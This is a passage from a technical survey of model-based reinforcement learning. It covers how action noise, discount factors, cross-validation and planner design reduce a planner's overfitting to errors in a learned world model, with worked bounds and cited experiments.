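- **A cancer simulator**, where the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. The two methods were again similar, but both did much worse if ε was badly set.

The state-action-specific weights came close to the best fixed setting or beat it, without tuning. This is useful when there is too little data to hold some out for choosing ε. The comparison did not include action noise.

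On River Swim, the agent did even better with a simple prior based on knowledge of the problem, which was that one action always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right. This is not quite true, but it is much closer to the truth than a uniform prior. River Swim also shows that the direction of a model's error can matter more than its size. If the model overestimates the chance of progress against the current, the agent still swims the right way, but a smaller underestimate can make it turn around.

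### A safe horizon

Instead of tuning the discount factor, a user could ask how long a horizon a given model error allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, whose theorem about misranked policies came up earlier, gives an exact answer for the worst case. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $d$ be the largest total-variation error in the model, which is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true probability of any set of next states. Let τ be the largest inversion the user will tolerate, meaning that no two policies may exist such that the model prefers one by more than τ while the real environment prefers the other by more than τ. This is guaranteed if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

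$$H(\tau, d) = \frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/d}}{2}.$$

With $d = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$, this is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler but slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\tau/d}$, which is 10 here.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's lemma. With horizon $h$, the predicted and real value of any policy differ by at most

$$h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)d}.$$

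At $h = 11$ and $d = 0.01$ this is $11 - 10 = 1$. If the first policy scores more than τ above the second under one model and more than τ below it under the other, the prediction error for at least one of the policies must exceed τ, which the lemma rules out.

A model based on counts needs a lot of data to reach an error of 0.01. If an action leads to five equally likely states, the average total-variation error after $n$ tries is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, so reaching 0.01 takes about 6,400 tries of that action in that state. At an error of 0.1, the safe horizon for $\tau = 1$ is only 4.2 steps.

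The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the earlier example with the swapped safe and risky actions reaches it exactly. For most models, though, it is loose. In the paper's two randomly generated pairs of models that misrank policies at $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. A user who chooses a horizon from the bound will usually plan over a shorter one than necessary and lose value as a result.

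Action noise lengthens the safe horizon a little. In the swapped example, softening both the learned model and the real environment with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.06 and lengthens the safe horizon for $\tau = 1$ from 4.2 to 5.1 steps. The longer horizon is guaranteed only if the agent also acts with the noise.

### Recent work on the planning horizon

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) study when planning with a short horizon loses little value. Their bound on the planning loss depends on how strongly the choice of action affects the next state and how much the value differs between states. If actions don't affect the next state at all, planning with a discount factor of zero is optimal. Any difference the model predicts between the actions' effects on the next state is then an error. A discount factor of zero removes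 this error completely, while action noise only multiplies it by $1-\varepsilon$.

They also argue for shorter horizons when the agent cannot see the full state. They took 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As the agent saw less, the discount factor above which its best policy stopped changing tended to fall. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart with a standard model-free learning algorithm. The highest discount factor, 0.98, did best with exact sensors. Some lower discount factors did better with a little sensor noise, and no agent learned the task when the noise was high.

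Planners in large learned models usually control the horizon by looking a fixed number of steps ahead and planning again after every step. *HaM-World* (2026) varied this number, normally 6, without changing the trained model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, planning took more than three times as long as at 6, and returns on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 percent lower. Planner overfitting could explain the lower returns, but longer action sequences are also harder to search with the same number of samples, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

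The horizon may not be the cause when a planner fails to reach distant goals. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner's success rate fell from 94 to 26 percent as the goals moved from 25 to 100 steps away. Replacing its measure of distance to the goal with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal is raised success to 98 percent at both distances, with the same model. But this improvement depended on an accurate model. With a less accurate one, the planner succeeded 34 percent of the time using the learned estimate and 70 percent using a simpler measure.

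One-step accuracy is not a reliable guide to choosing a horizon either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. At the longer of two horizons, planning with either of the two most accurate versions did worse than acting at random. The paper suggests that sharper predictions led the planner to choose extreme actions and overshoot the goal, which the measure of success penalised only at the end of the plan.

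Lowering the discount factor also doesn't move the plan steadily from long-term to short-term goals. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent goes left at very low and very high discount factors and right in between. For example, suppose the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 4 after four steps, while the right branch gives 3 after one step. The right branch then has the higher discounted return for discount factors between about 0.36 and 0.75. If the task's own discount factor is 0.99, the left branch is the correct choice. Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 makes the agent go right even with a perfect model, but lowering it to 0 makes it go left.

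A single discount factor may be unsuitable for the whole task, and *AdaGamma* (2026) lets the discount factor vary from state to state. Noise has a similar effect without anyone choosing the values. Noise of 0.2 acts like a discount factor of 0.85 on the ledge and like no discounting on the road.

This difference matters most on long tasks with a single distant reward, where *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) considers a lower discount factor infeasible. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 50 steps away, a distraction worth 0.1 is one step away, and $\gamma = 0.99$. After discounting, the goal is worth 0.61 and the distraction 0.10. At a planning discount of 0.95, the goal's value falls to 0.08 and the planner takes the distraction. If we instead keep $\gamma = 0.99$ and add noise of 0.1, the goal is still worth 0.57 when each random action just wastes a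 step. But if only one of four actions is safe at each step and the others end the task, the same noise cuts the goal's value to 0.01, and the planner again takes the distraction.

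## Choosing the amount of noise

Choosing ε requires weighing the bias that noise adds against the model error it removes. Arumugam and colleagues put both in one inequality, which holds for any restricted set of policies.

### The general bound

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the planner searches, such as the noisy policies with rate ε. Let $\pi^*$ be the best of all policies in the real environment $M$, let $\rho$ be the best policy in $\Pi$ for $M$, and let $\hat\rho$ be the policy in $\Pi$ that scores best in the learned model $\hat M$. Adding and subtracting predicted values gives

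$$V_M^{\pi^*} - V_M^{\hat\rho} = \left(V_M^{\pi^*} - V_M^{\rho}\right) + \left(V_M^{\rho} - V_{\hat M}^{\rho}\right) + \left(V_{\hat M}^{\rho} - V_{\hat M}^{\hat\rho}\right) + \left(V_{\hat M}^{\hat\rho} - V_M^{\hat\rho}\right).$$

The first bracket is the bias. The third is never positive, because no policy in $\Pi$ has a higher predicted value than $\hat\rho$. The second and fourth each compare the real and predicted value of a single policy, so neither can exceed the largest such difference in $\Pi$. Therefore

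$$V_M^{\pi^*} - V_M^{\hat\rho} \;\le\; \left(V_M^{\pi^*} - V_M^{\rho}\right) + 2\max_{p \in \Pi}\left|V_M^{p} - V_{\hat M}^{p}\right|.$$

To apply this to noise, let $\Pi$ be all policies that give every action a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$. The best policy in this set is always an ε-greedy one. The set shrinks as ε rises, so more noise never lowers the bias or raises the largest value error. More data reduces the value error but doesn't change the bias. Noise then has less error to remove but adds the same bias, so the best ε should fall.

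For example, suppose the bias is $50\varepsilon^2$ and the error term is $40(1-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ samples. Their sum is smallest at $\varepsilon = 0.4/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the best noise rate. With other curves, the minimum can be at zero noise or full noise. It is in between only if a little noise reduces the error more than it increases the bias, and a lot of noise increases the bias more than it reduces the error.

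The bound also includes errors that don't affect which policy the planner chooses. If the model overrates every policy by the same amount, the second and fourth brackets cancel, but the bound adds their magnitudes. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the set contains a single policy, so the planner can't choose wrongly, but the bound still includes twice that policy's value error.

### The test on random MDPs

Arumugam and colleagues tested noisy planning on the random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions that Jiang and colleagues had used, again with 1,000 datasets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 short trajectories. They added action noise to the estimated transitions at rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, planned with each noisy model, and measured the resulting loss in the real environment.

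As noise increased, the average loss first fell and then rose. The noise rate with the lowest loss decreased as the number of trajectories grew. If noise acts exactly like a lower discount factor, the best rate fell from about 0.6 to 0.34, as calculated earlier.

Those rates are very high and are not a safe default for other tasks. Even the largest datasets had only about 25 samples per state-action pair, and in these environments one wrong action rarely does lasting damage. In the earlier example with traps, an agent that acts with a noise rate of 0.1 loses 89 percent of the achievable value.

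### Why counting policies does not explain the gain

Arumugam and colleagues explain the fall in the error term by the number of policies: noise leaves the planner fewer to choose from. Their limit on this term is the one from the discount bound, with the task's own $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma_p$:

$$2\max_{p \in \Pi}\left|V_M^{p} - V_{\hat M}^{p}\right| \;\le\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{q}}.$$

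Noise affects the right-hand side only through $|\Pi|$. The total number of ε-greedy policies is the same at any noise rate below 1, because there is one for every way of assigning preferred actions (1,024 in this case). So the argument counts only policies that could be optimal for some transition function. The team estimated this number by keeping the rewards fixed, generating random transition functions and collecting the different optimal policies. The estimate fell gradually as ε rose.

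But the number of policies appears inside a logarithm and a square root. At 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is 13.6 with 1,024 policies and 6.7 with one, so even cutting the number from 1,024 to 1 shrinks the term by only about 30 percent ($\sqrt{6.7/13.6} \approx 0.7$). The real reduction is probably smaller, because the fitted formula in the team's companion estimate for the discount factor gives only about 20 policies at $\gamma = 0.99$, and going from 20 to 1 shrinks the term by 17 percent.

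The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ stays at 10,000 here. With $R = 1$ and 25 samples per pair, the term is about 10,400 for 1,024 policies and 7,300 for one, although no policy can lose more than 100. Getting the term below 100 takes about 270,000 samples per pair for 1,024 policies, or 134,000 for one.

Adding the bound on the bias does not produce a minimum at an intermediate ε if the logarithm of the number of policies falls linearly to zero as ε goes from 0 to 1. Both terms are then concave in ε, so their sum is smallest at one of the two ends. At about 24,400 samples per pair, the sum is 334 at both ends and 417 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With less data the minimum is at $\varepsilon = 1$, and with more data it is at $\varepsilon = 0$. The U-shaped curves in the experiment therefore don't follow from counting policies.

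The general bound is still correct, because noise can reduce the value error in other ways, as it did in the earlier example with the swapped safe and risky actions.

In the random MDPs, the main reason is probably the shorter horizon, since noise of 0.1 there acts much like a discount factor of 0.891. The discount bound for that plan contains $1/(1-0.891)^2 \approx 84$ instead of 10,000. Arumugam and colleagues also raise this possibility, explaining that a chain of random actions makes distant states harder to predict, so those states count for less.

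They leave open whether choosing ε and the planning discount $\gamma_p$ together works better than choosing only one of them. In a densely connected environment, choosing both shouldn't matter much, because the plan depends almost entirely on the product $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma_p$. A joint search makes more sense where noise and discounting lead to different plans, as in the ledge and road examples.

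### Cross-validation

None of these bounds is tight enough to set ε, so the choice has to come from data. Jiang and colleagues chose the discount factor by cross-validation, and the same procedure works for noise with a change to the planning step:

1. Choose a grid of noise rates that includes zero.
2. Split the recorded steps at random into $k$ equal parts, or folds.
3. For each fold, fit a validation model to that fold and a training model to all the others.
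4. For each noise rate, soften the training model and plan in it.
5. Compute the value of each plan in the validation model, using the task's own discount factor. Leave the noise out if the agent will act without it.
6. Average the values over the folds, pick the noise rate with the highest average, and plan again with a model fitted to all the data.

Jiang and colleagues tested three-fold cross-validation on 10,000 random MDPs against fixed planning discounts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99. The low discount did badly when there were many trajectories and the high one did badly when there were few, so no fixed value was best throughout. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at every data size. They did not test it for choosing ε, but the similar loss curves suggest that it would work about as well for noise on the same MDPs.

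A grid of noise rates in steps of 0.1 was fine for the random MDPs, but on a long task with irreversible mistakes the useful rates may all be below 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a grid such as 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 covers both cases. It includes zero because regularisation sometimes doesn't help, as Rathnam and colleagues found on Two Goals with data from a good policy. Many noise rates will give the same plan. In the ledge and road example the plan changes only once, at about 0.15, so a grid of any size produces at most two plans to compare.

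Jiang and colleagues warn that the validation values are biased. The held-out transition probabilities are right on average, but a policy's value is not a linear function of them. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent stays there with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into a dead end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the state's true value is 9.2. With ten held-out samples, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them includes the fall, and the validation model then gives a value of 100. The average validation value is about 40 with ten samples and 10 with 100 samples.

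Here the bias favours a risky plan, and so too little noise. The opposite bias is also possible. A short-sighted policy may do well in a model fitted to a small validation set, because such a model is less random than the real environment.

Small datasets cause two further problems. Five trajectories of ten steps give about 17 steps per fold, so roughly eight of the 20 state-action pairs don't appear in a given fold, and the validation model has to use a default for them. The training models are also fitted to only two thirds of the data, and since the best ε falls with more data, the chosen rate will tend to be slightly too high for the final model. Using more folds would reduce this bias but leave more pairs missing from each fold. Rathnam and colleagues (2024) prefer a formula to cross-validation because the datasets that need regularisation are usually too small to split.

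Cross-validation also detects only errors that differ between the training and validation models. If both are networks too small for the task, or if the agent has never seen the end of a certain road, both can make the same mistake, and a plan that exploits it will pass validation. A different kind of validation model may help. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) describes a "calibration model" that predicts outcomes from the most similar recorded steps and is used only to compare settings for an agent that will later learn online. The setting that does best in such a model must also do best in reality, but the model's value predictions don't need to be accurate.

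Importance sampling avoids the need for a validation model by reweighting recorded trajectories by how likely the new plan was to produce them, but very few trajectories may match the plan. If the data come from random choices among four actions, only about one ten-step trajectory in a million matches a given plan throughout. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe tuning from recorded data as a long-standing problem, since the alternatives to importance sampling have their own settings to choose.

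### A few real trials

When trials are safe, even a few can settle choices that the recorded data cannot. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) argues this for choosing among learned models, after using simulated locomotion tasks to examine the limits of validation error and of evaluation from recorded data.

The trials don't have to be divided equally. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates choosing among trained policies with a bandit algorithm, which gives the next trial to a policy that has scored well so far or has had few trials. For noisy planning, the candidates would be the plans from the grid, except any that did badly in cross-validation.

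The optimizer's curse applies here too. Suppose ten plans are equally good, the return of a single trial has a standard deviation of 20, and each plan is tried four times. The best-looking plan will then appear, on average, about 15 better than it is. A user who needs to know how well the chosen plan works should run fresh trials of that plan alone.

### Lowering the noise as data accumulate

An agent that keeps collecting data should reduce ε as its model improves. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) tested similar schedules that raised the planning discount factor as the model improved. Their agent faced 15 similar random MDPs in turn and used what it had learned from earlier ones to improve its model of the next. One schedule set the discount to $1 - N^{-1/5}$, where $N$ grows with the effective number of samples, giving 0.75 at $N = 1{,}000$ and 0.9 at $N = 100{,}000$.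 In an environment where noise and discounting are equivalent, these discounts correspond to noise rates of 0.24 and 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

A second schedule followed the shape of a bound on the planning loss and started from a value chosen by the user. Both schedules beat planning with the full discount factor, and as the agent saw more tasks, they also beat the best fixed discount factor. Khetarpal and colleagues caution that the bound may be loose and may differ in shape from the true loss, so they use it only as a guide.

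### Different noise in different states

A single noise rate has to suit both places where mistakes are harmless and places where they are fatal. Shani and colleagues tested an alternative to a single rate on T-Cliff-Walking, the earlier example with a narrow passage beside a cliff. Their agents learned by trial and error, so they needed enough noise to find the passage, and a uniform rate of 0.1 worked badly. But at a uniform rate of 0.3, the best plan given that noise avoids the passage.

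The team therefore used a noise level of 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, and 0.3 elsewhere. Across 2,000 runs per algorithm, this change improved the results of both algorithms that allowed for noise when estimating values. It did not help ordinary Q-learning, which does not account for the noise.

The bound on the bias explains the choice. With a separate rate $\varepsilon(s)$ for each state, the bias is at most

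$$\frac{\max_s \varepsilon(s)L(s)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L(s)$ is again the average cost of one random action in $s$. In the earlier cliff example, noise of 0.1 everywhere gives a bound of about 5. Lowering the rate to 0.003 next to the cliff reduces the bound to 0.15 without changing the noise on open floor.

This test had no learned model, however, and the advice can be wrong when the model is inaccurate. Reducing the noise beside a cliff also reduces the penalty for walking there, which is dangerous if the model is wrong about the edge. Arumugam and colleagues suggest instead regularising less where the model is more accurate. Both rules would reduce the noise in a dangerous passage that the agent has crossed hundreds of times. If the agent has crossed it only twice, the rules conflict, and a user worried about model error should keep the noise.

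For a model based on counts, a short calculation gives a starting point for the second rule. Suppose the agent has tried each action in a state $n$ times, and the outcomes of all the actions are about equally random. The expected squared error of the softened transition probabilities for action $a$ is then smallest at

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{K}{K+n}, \qquad K = \left(1-\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\frac{\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,(1-T(s' \mid s,a))}{\sum_{s'}\left(T(s' \mid s,a)-\bar T(s' \mid s)\right)^2},$$

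where $\bar T$ is the average over all actions. This has the same form as the formula that Rathnam and colleagues derived for a uniform prior. If two actions reach a certain state with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and otherwise both reach the same other state, the best rate is 0.15 after five tries of each and 0.02 after fifty. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.91 after five tries and still 0.5 after fifty, because averaging two nearly identical actions loses little. The formula needs the true probabilities, and better transition estimates don't always give a better plan, so its results are candidates to test rather than final settings.

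### Signs of too little and too much noise

The following suggest that ε is too low:

- As ε falls, the plan's predicted value keeps rising while its value in the validation model drops. Jiang and colleagues saw the equivalent pattern for the discount factor when they compared predicted and real values. A gap between the two is normal at any setting, so the trend matters more than its size.
- Models fitted to different folds give different preferred actions in states the agent visits often, and those differences change the plan's value noticeably.
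- The plan depends on actions the agent has tried only once or twice.

These suggest that it is too high:

- The agent stays near the start and collects small rewards, as in T-Cliff-Walking, or makes long detours around places that the data show to be safe.
- Plans made with less noise score higher in nearly every fold.
- The plan hardly changes when the amount of data doubles, and it is close to the plan at $\varepsilon = 1$.
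- The values of different actions in the softened model are so close that rounding errors decide between them.

If the validation score is nearly the same across the grid, the noise rate may not matter for this task, or the training and validation models may share the same error. The quickest way to find out is to try the two most different plans in the real environment.

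## Noise in large learned world models

A robot that plans from camera images uses a world model to predict a compressed description of the next image, called a latent state. It has no table of states on which to solve the noisy Bellman equation, so its planner tries out action sequences in the model. These systems use a lot of randomness, but mostly for purposes other than planning with action noise.

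### Three places to put randomness

The most common planner for such models is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, runs each through the model, scores the predicted outcomes, and fits a new normal distribution to the best-scoring sequences. After several rounds the distribution narrows to a single plan. The agent executes the start of that plan and plans again. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) works similarly but gives better sequences exponentially more weight in the fit.

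The noise in CEM and MPPI only helps the search. The planner scores every sequence as if the agent will carry it out exactly, so a narrow false peak in the model's predictions keeps its full height. With few samples the search may happen to miss the peak, but a larger computing budget removes that protection. *HaM-World* also adds noise to actions while the agent collects data, but it does so after planning, so this noise doesn't affect the scores either.

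Noise in the model perturbs the predicted outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) scores each action sequence by its average reward over many trajectories sampled from a probabilistic model. This sampling changes the scores, but the agent can still choose any plan, and the scoring assumes that it carries out the plan's actions exactly.

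The earlier sections describe the method of noise in the score. Each plan gets the average score of its randomly altered versions, so the planner in effect chooses among noisy policies.

| Where the noise enters | Changes a plan's score? | Restricts the planner to noisy policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The search for candidates | No | No |
| The model's predictions | Yes | No, in general |
| The actions, when scoring a plan | Yes | Yes |

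The softened model is an exception to the middle row. It restricts the planner because it mixes each action's outcome only with the outcomes of other actions in the same state.

### How much depends on the search

Search noise can matter a great deal for reasons unrelated to planner overfitting. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, takes actions as input in blocks of five. Its standard CEM planner draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel and the average action in a block varies little. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead drew one action per block and held it for all five steps. Across three world models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models, scoring rules and number of simulated sequences. They conclude that the planner caused at least 55 percent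 of the original failures, or at least 38 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The gain from holding actions seems more likely to come from a better search than from less overfitting. Holding actions shrinks the search space, from 50 numbers to 10 on the block-pushing task, which could reduce overfitting. But on the one model where Yin and colleagues tested this, success was just as high when the final search space was no longer small.

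With a different planner, which executes a single sampled plan, held actions helped on the two navigation tasks but hurt on the block-pushing task. On block pushing, 35 percent of the five-step movements this planner proposed went beyond the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 percent under CEM.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested CEM and MPPI with 128 times as many action sequences per round on two tasks in which a simulated robot drives to goals around hazards. On the task with fewer hazards, CEM's return fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 18 to 26 percent. MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15 with almost the same share of violations. On the other task, both planners collected more reward and violations changed little. Only one of the four comparisons therefore looks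 like planner overfitting, and chance could explain it because each figure comes from only 120 episodes.

### Averaging a plan's score over perturbed actions

A small change to the scoring step turns a sampling planner into a noisy one. Let $J(a)$ be the model's predicted return for the action sequence $a = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$. The planner replaces it with

$$\bar J(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(\tilde a^{(k)}\big),$$

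where each $\tilde a^{(k)}$ is a copy of the sequence in which every action has a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. With Gaussian noise instead, the average is the smoothing described earlier. One search round works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ noise patterns, each of which fixes the steps to alter and the random actions to use there.
2. Apply the same $K$ patterns to every candidate sequence and run all the copies through the model.
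3. Rank the candidates by their average score and refit the distribution to the best ones.
4. Draw new patterns for the next round.

After the last round, the agent executes the start of the plan without noise. If the model takes actions as input in blocks, the noise should replace or shift a whole block, because independent Gaussian noise on each of five actions shifts their average by only 0.45 times as much as noise held constant across the block.

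Sharing the patterns among candidates matters because of the optimizer's curse. If 300 equally good candidates each get ten separate draws, the best average is too high by about 0.9 times the standard deviation of a single draw, and the planner picks the luckiest candidate. Shared patterns give all candidates the same disturbances, and fresh patterns in each round keep the search from fitting one set. In Song and Lee's rounding experiments, new errors shared by all candidates did the least damage, which supports this choice.

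The method multiplies the number of simulated sequences by $K$, but a graphics processor can run many of them at once. In Younger's small model, planning one step with CEM took 0.03 seconds with 512 sequences per round and 0.33 seconds with 32,768. Scoring 512 candidates under 64 noise patterns each would therefore take about eleven times as long as ordinary planning, even though it simulates 64 times as many sequences. Larger image models would probably gain less from running sequences in parallel.

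Unlike a policy in the noisy Bellman equation, the fixed sequence in this procedure cannot react to a random action. Suppose an agent must take ten steps to the right along a corridor, and any of the three wrong actions leaves it where it is. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, all ten steps succeed with probability $0.925^{10} \approx 0.46$. If only reaching the goal counts, the sequence loses more than half its score, although an agent that replans would arrive only about one step late on average.

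So averaging over fixed action sequences exaggerates the harm from noise and can make the agent too cautious. A learned estimate of the value at the end of the plan, which HaM-World's planner already uses, reduces the problem because a sequence that ends one step short still receives most of the value. Another solution is to search over policies that react to the predicted state.

### The temperature experiment

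In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the best-known use of noise against model exploitation, which put the noise in the model. They recorded a player acting at random in a version of the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. One network learned to compress each image, and another learned to predict a probability distribution over the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model.

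*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the experiment as an example of model exploitation. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature τ, which makes the sampled predictions more random. At $\tau = 1.15$, the best controller survived an average of 959 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, with a standard deviation of 556 over 100 real games. The game required an average of 750. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports 918 steps in the model instead of 959, but the same score in the real game.

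Controllers usually do worse in the real environment than in the learned model, but this one did better in the game because the noisy model was harder. According to the conference version, raising τ helps prevent the controller from exploiting the model's imperfections.

However, raising the temperature differs from adding action noise because it makes the fireballs move less predictably, which random button-pressing by the player could not do. It therefore protects against wrong predictions about the fireballs, including errors that are the same whatever the player does. Action noise would instead penalise dodges that need exact timing. The experiment shows that noise in training can coincide with good transfer to the real game, but it covers only one game and doesn't test noisy planning.

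### Entropy bonuses

Agents in the Dreamer family also learn inside a model. As *SAFER* (2026) describes, they train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values, on imagined trajectories. When the agent acts, the actor chooses directly, without a search. Later versions of Dreamer add an entropy bonus to the actor's objective, which rewards it for keeping its choices random. With discrete actions, the actor maximises

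$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \eta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

in each state, where η sets the size of the bonus. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$. If all actions have the same value the actor chooses uniformly, and if one is much better the actor takes it almost every time.

The actor therefore behaves less randomly where the model predicts that precision matters. In the earlier example with the ledge (worth 10) and the road (worth 7), the actor takes the right action at each step of the ledge about 98 percent of the time, even with a large bonus of $\eta = 2$. The ledge keeps a value of 9.4, so the actor still prefers it, whereas planning with a noise rate of 0.2 led to the road.

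Some other algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, count future bonuses as part of the value. This adds $6\eta \ln 4$ to the value of the six-step road, which then exceeds the value of the ledge once η is above about 0.36. For a harmless road twice as long, the threshold would be 0.18, so counting future bonuses favours long detours through safe places.

An entropy bonus rewards randomness without requiring it, so the actor can still choose almost exact plans. A developer could turn imagined training into noisy planning by replacing the actor's choice with a random action at rate ε in every imagined trajectory and training the critic on the results. The actor would then learn to react to random actions, which avoids the problem with fixed sequences.

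### Recent measurements of planners and model error

In HaM-World's horizon test, the effect of looking 20 steps ahead instead of 6 differed widely between tasks. The return fell from 254 to 36 when the agent had to spin an object with a finger, but rose from 58.9 to 61.7 when it had to swing up a pole on a cart. The size of the prediction error doesn't explain the difference. At 20 steps the error was largest on a third task, reaching for a target, where the return fell by only 16 percent. Errors matter when they change the ranking of the plans. HaM-World tested the ranking directly at its usual horizon by scoring 64 action sequences from each of 600 starting situations. The model ranked the sequence that was actually best first in 33 percent of the situations, compared with 15 percent for TD-MPC2.

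Younger compared the return predicted for each executed plan with the return the robot then collected. With plans of 10 steps, the prediction was too high by 2.05 to 2.19, depending on the planner. The range was 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. These errors are large, since CEM and MPPI collected average returns of only about 0.4 to 1.2 per episode with 10-step plans in the comparison of sampling budgets. But the errors were nearly the same for all the planners, even though they searched in quite different ways. Younger attributes them to the value estimate at the end of each plan, which was deliberately trained to be above the average. Such an error raises the scores of all plans by similar amounts, so averaging over random actions would not remove it, but it also has little effect on which plan is chosen.

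In other systems, the errors do affect the choice of plan. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) studied a small model for pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The model predicted that the plans it selected would make 10.9 pixels of progress on average, but they made 1.2. When Pandya kept the learned policy's proposals but scored them in the exact simulator, the share of the target covered rose by 12.2 percentage points. Generating the proposals with the simulator and keeping the learned scores made no detectable difference. The weak point was therefore the scoring, which is the step that noise-averaging changes.

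In the same study, when the model had learned only from demonstrations, its predictions of the block's movement under random actions were slightly worse than assuming the agent did nothing. Averaging a plan's score over such predictions would add error, which is a serious obstacle to using uniform noise. Pandya then added simulated training data in which the recorded actions were randomly altered. This cut the error under random actions to less than a third of its previous value and raised coverage from 44 to 78 percent. The model may therefore need to be trained on noisy actions before adding noise to the score can help.

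In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to improve plans inside a fixed world model, for tasks in which a robot arm moves a cube. One of their two world models, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it. They ran the trained planner, added its attempts to the model's training data, and retrained both the model and the planner, after which these false grasps became much rarer.

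The score rose most with their other world model, PLDM, from 66.6 to 84.8 percent on goals 25 steps away. This score measures success relative to a robot that does nothing, which succeeds 56 percent of the time. The plain success rate rose from 85.3 to 93.3 percent. The better model may not account for all of the gain, because they also retrained the planner and used validation tasks to choose between two rounds of retraining.

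Whether action noise would have prevented the false grasps depends on where the model wrongly predicts success. Suppose a grasp works within 1 cm of the cube's centre, but the model predicts success anywhere within 3 cm. A planner without noise rates aiming at the centre and aiming 2 cm to the side equally. With Gaussian noise of 1 cm, the predicted success rates are 99.7 and 84 percent, so the planner aims at the centre and the real grasp works. But if the model predicts success from 1 cm on one side of the centre to 5 cm on the other, the planner with noise aims 2 cm off-centre and misses every time. Retraining corrects the model in both cases.

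Some planning failures come mainly from how the planner measures distance to the goal, rather than from how it predicts movement. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, this measure stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. Action noise is unlikely to fix this, because the measure is wrong for distant places however the agent reaches them.

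### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test of ε-greedy or noise-averaged planning in a large learned model. *PhyLatent* (2026) comes close. It added noise to the model's predictions during planning and, in a separate test, to the actions after CEM had chosen them. Its model outperformed the comparison model at every noise level. But the experiment measured how well the two models withstand noise, and the planner never took the action noise into account.

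A direct test could use Pandya's block-pushing task, where the exact simulator can replace the learned model. It would compare these planners from the same starting positions:

- ordinary CEM
- CEM with noise-averaged scores, at several noise levels, executed without noise
- ordinary CEM with as many simulated sequences as the noise-averaged version
- ordinary CEM with a shorter horizon
- ordinary and noise-averaged CEM with the exact simulator in place of the learned model.

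If the model takes actions in blocks, the planners should hold each action constant for a whole block, so that a poor search doesn't hide the effect of the noise. One version should draw the random actions from a uniform distribution, and another from an estimate of the policy that collected the data. Training the model on different amounts of data would show whether the best noise level falls as the model improves, as it did in the random MDPs.

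The test would need more episodes than usual. An 80 percent chance of detecting a statistically significant improvement from 90 to 95 percent success requires about 430 episodes per planner, while Yin and colleagues used 96 or 150 per setting. Starting all planners from the same positions may reduce the number somewhat.

The exact simulator is the most important control, because noise can help even when the simulator is perfect by smoothing an irregular search problem, as it did for the one-legged robot in an earlier section. If noise-averaging raises success by 6 points in the learned model and by 5 in the simulator, nearly all of the gain comes from an easier search. If it raises success in the learned model and lowers it in the simulator, the noise is protecting the plan from model error, and the drop in the simulator measures how much the noise reduces success when there is no model error.

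## Worst-case planning and staying close to the data

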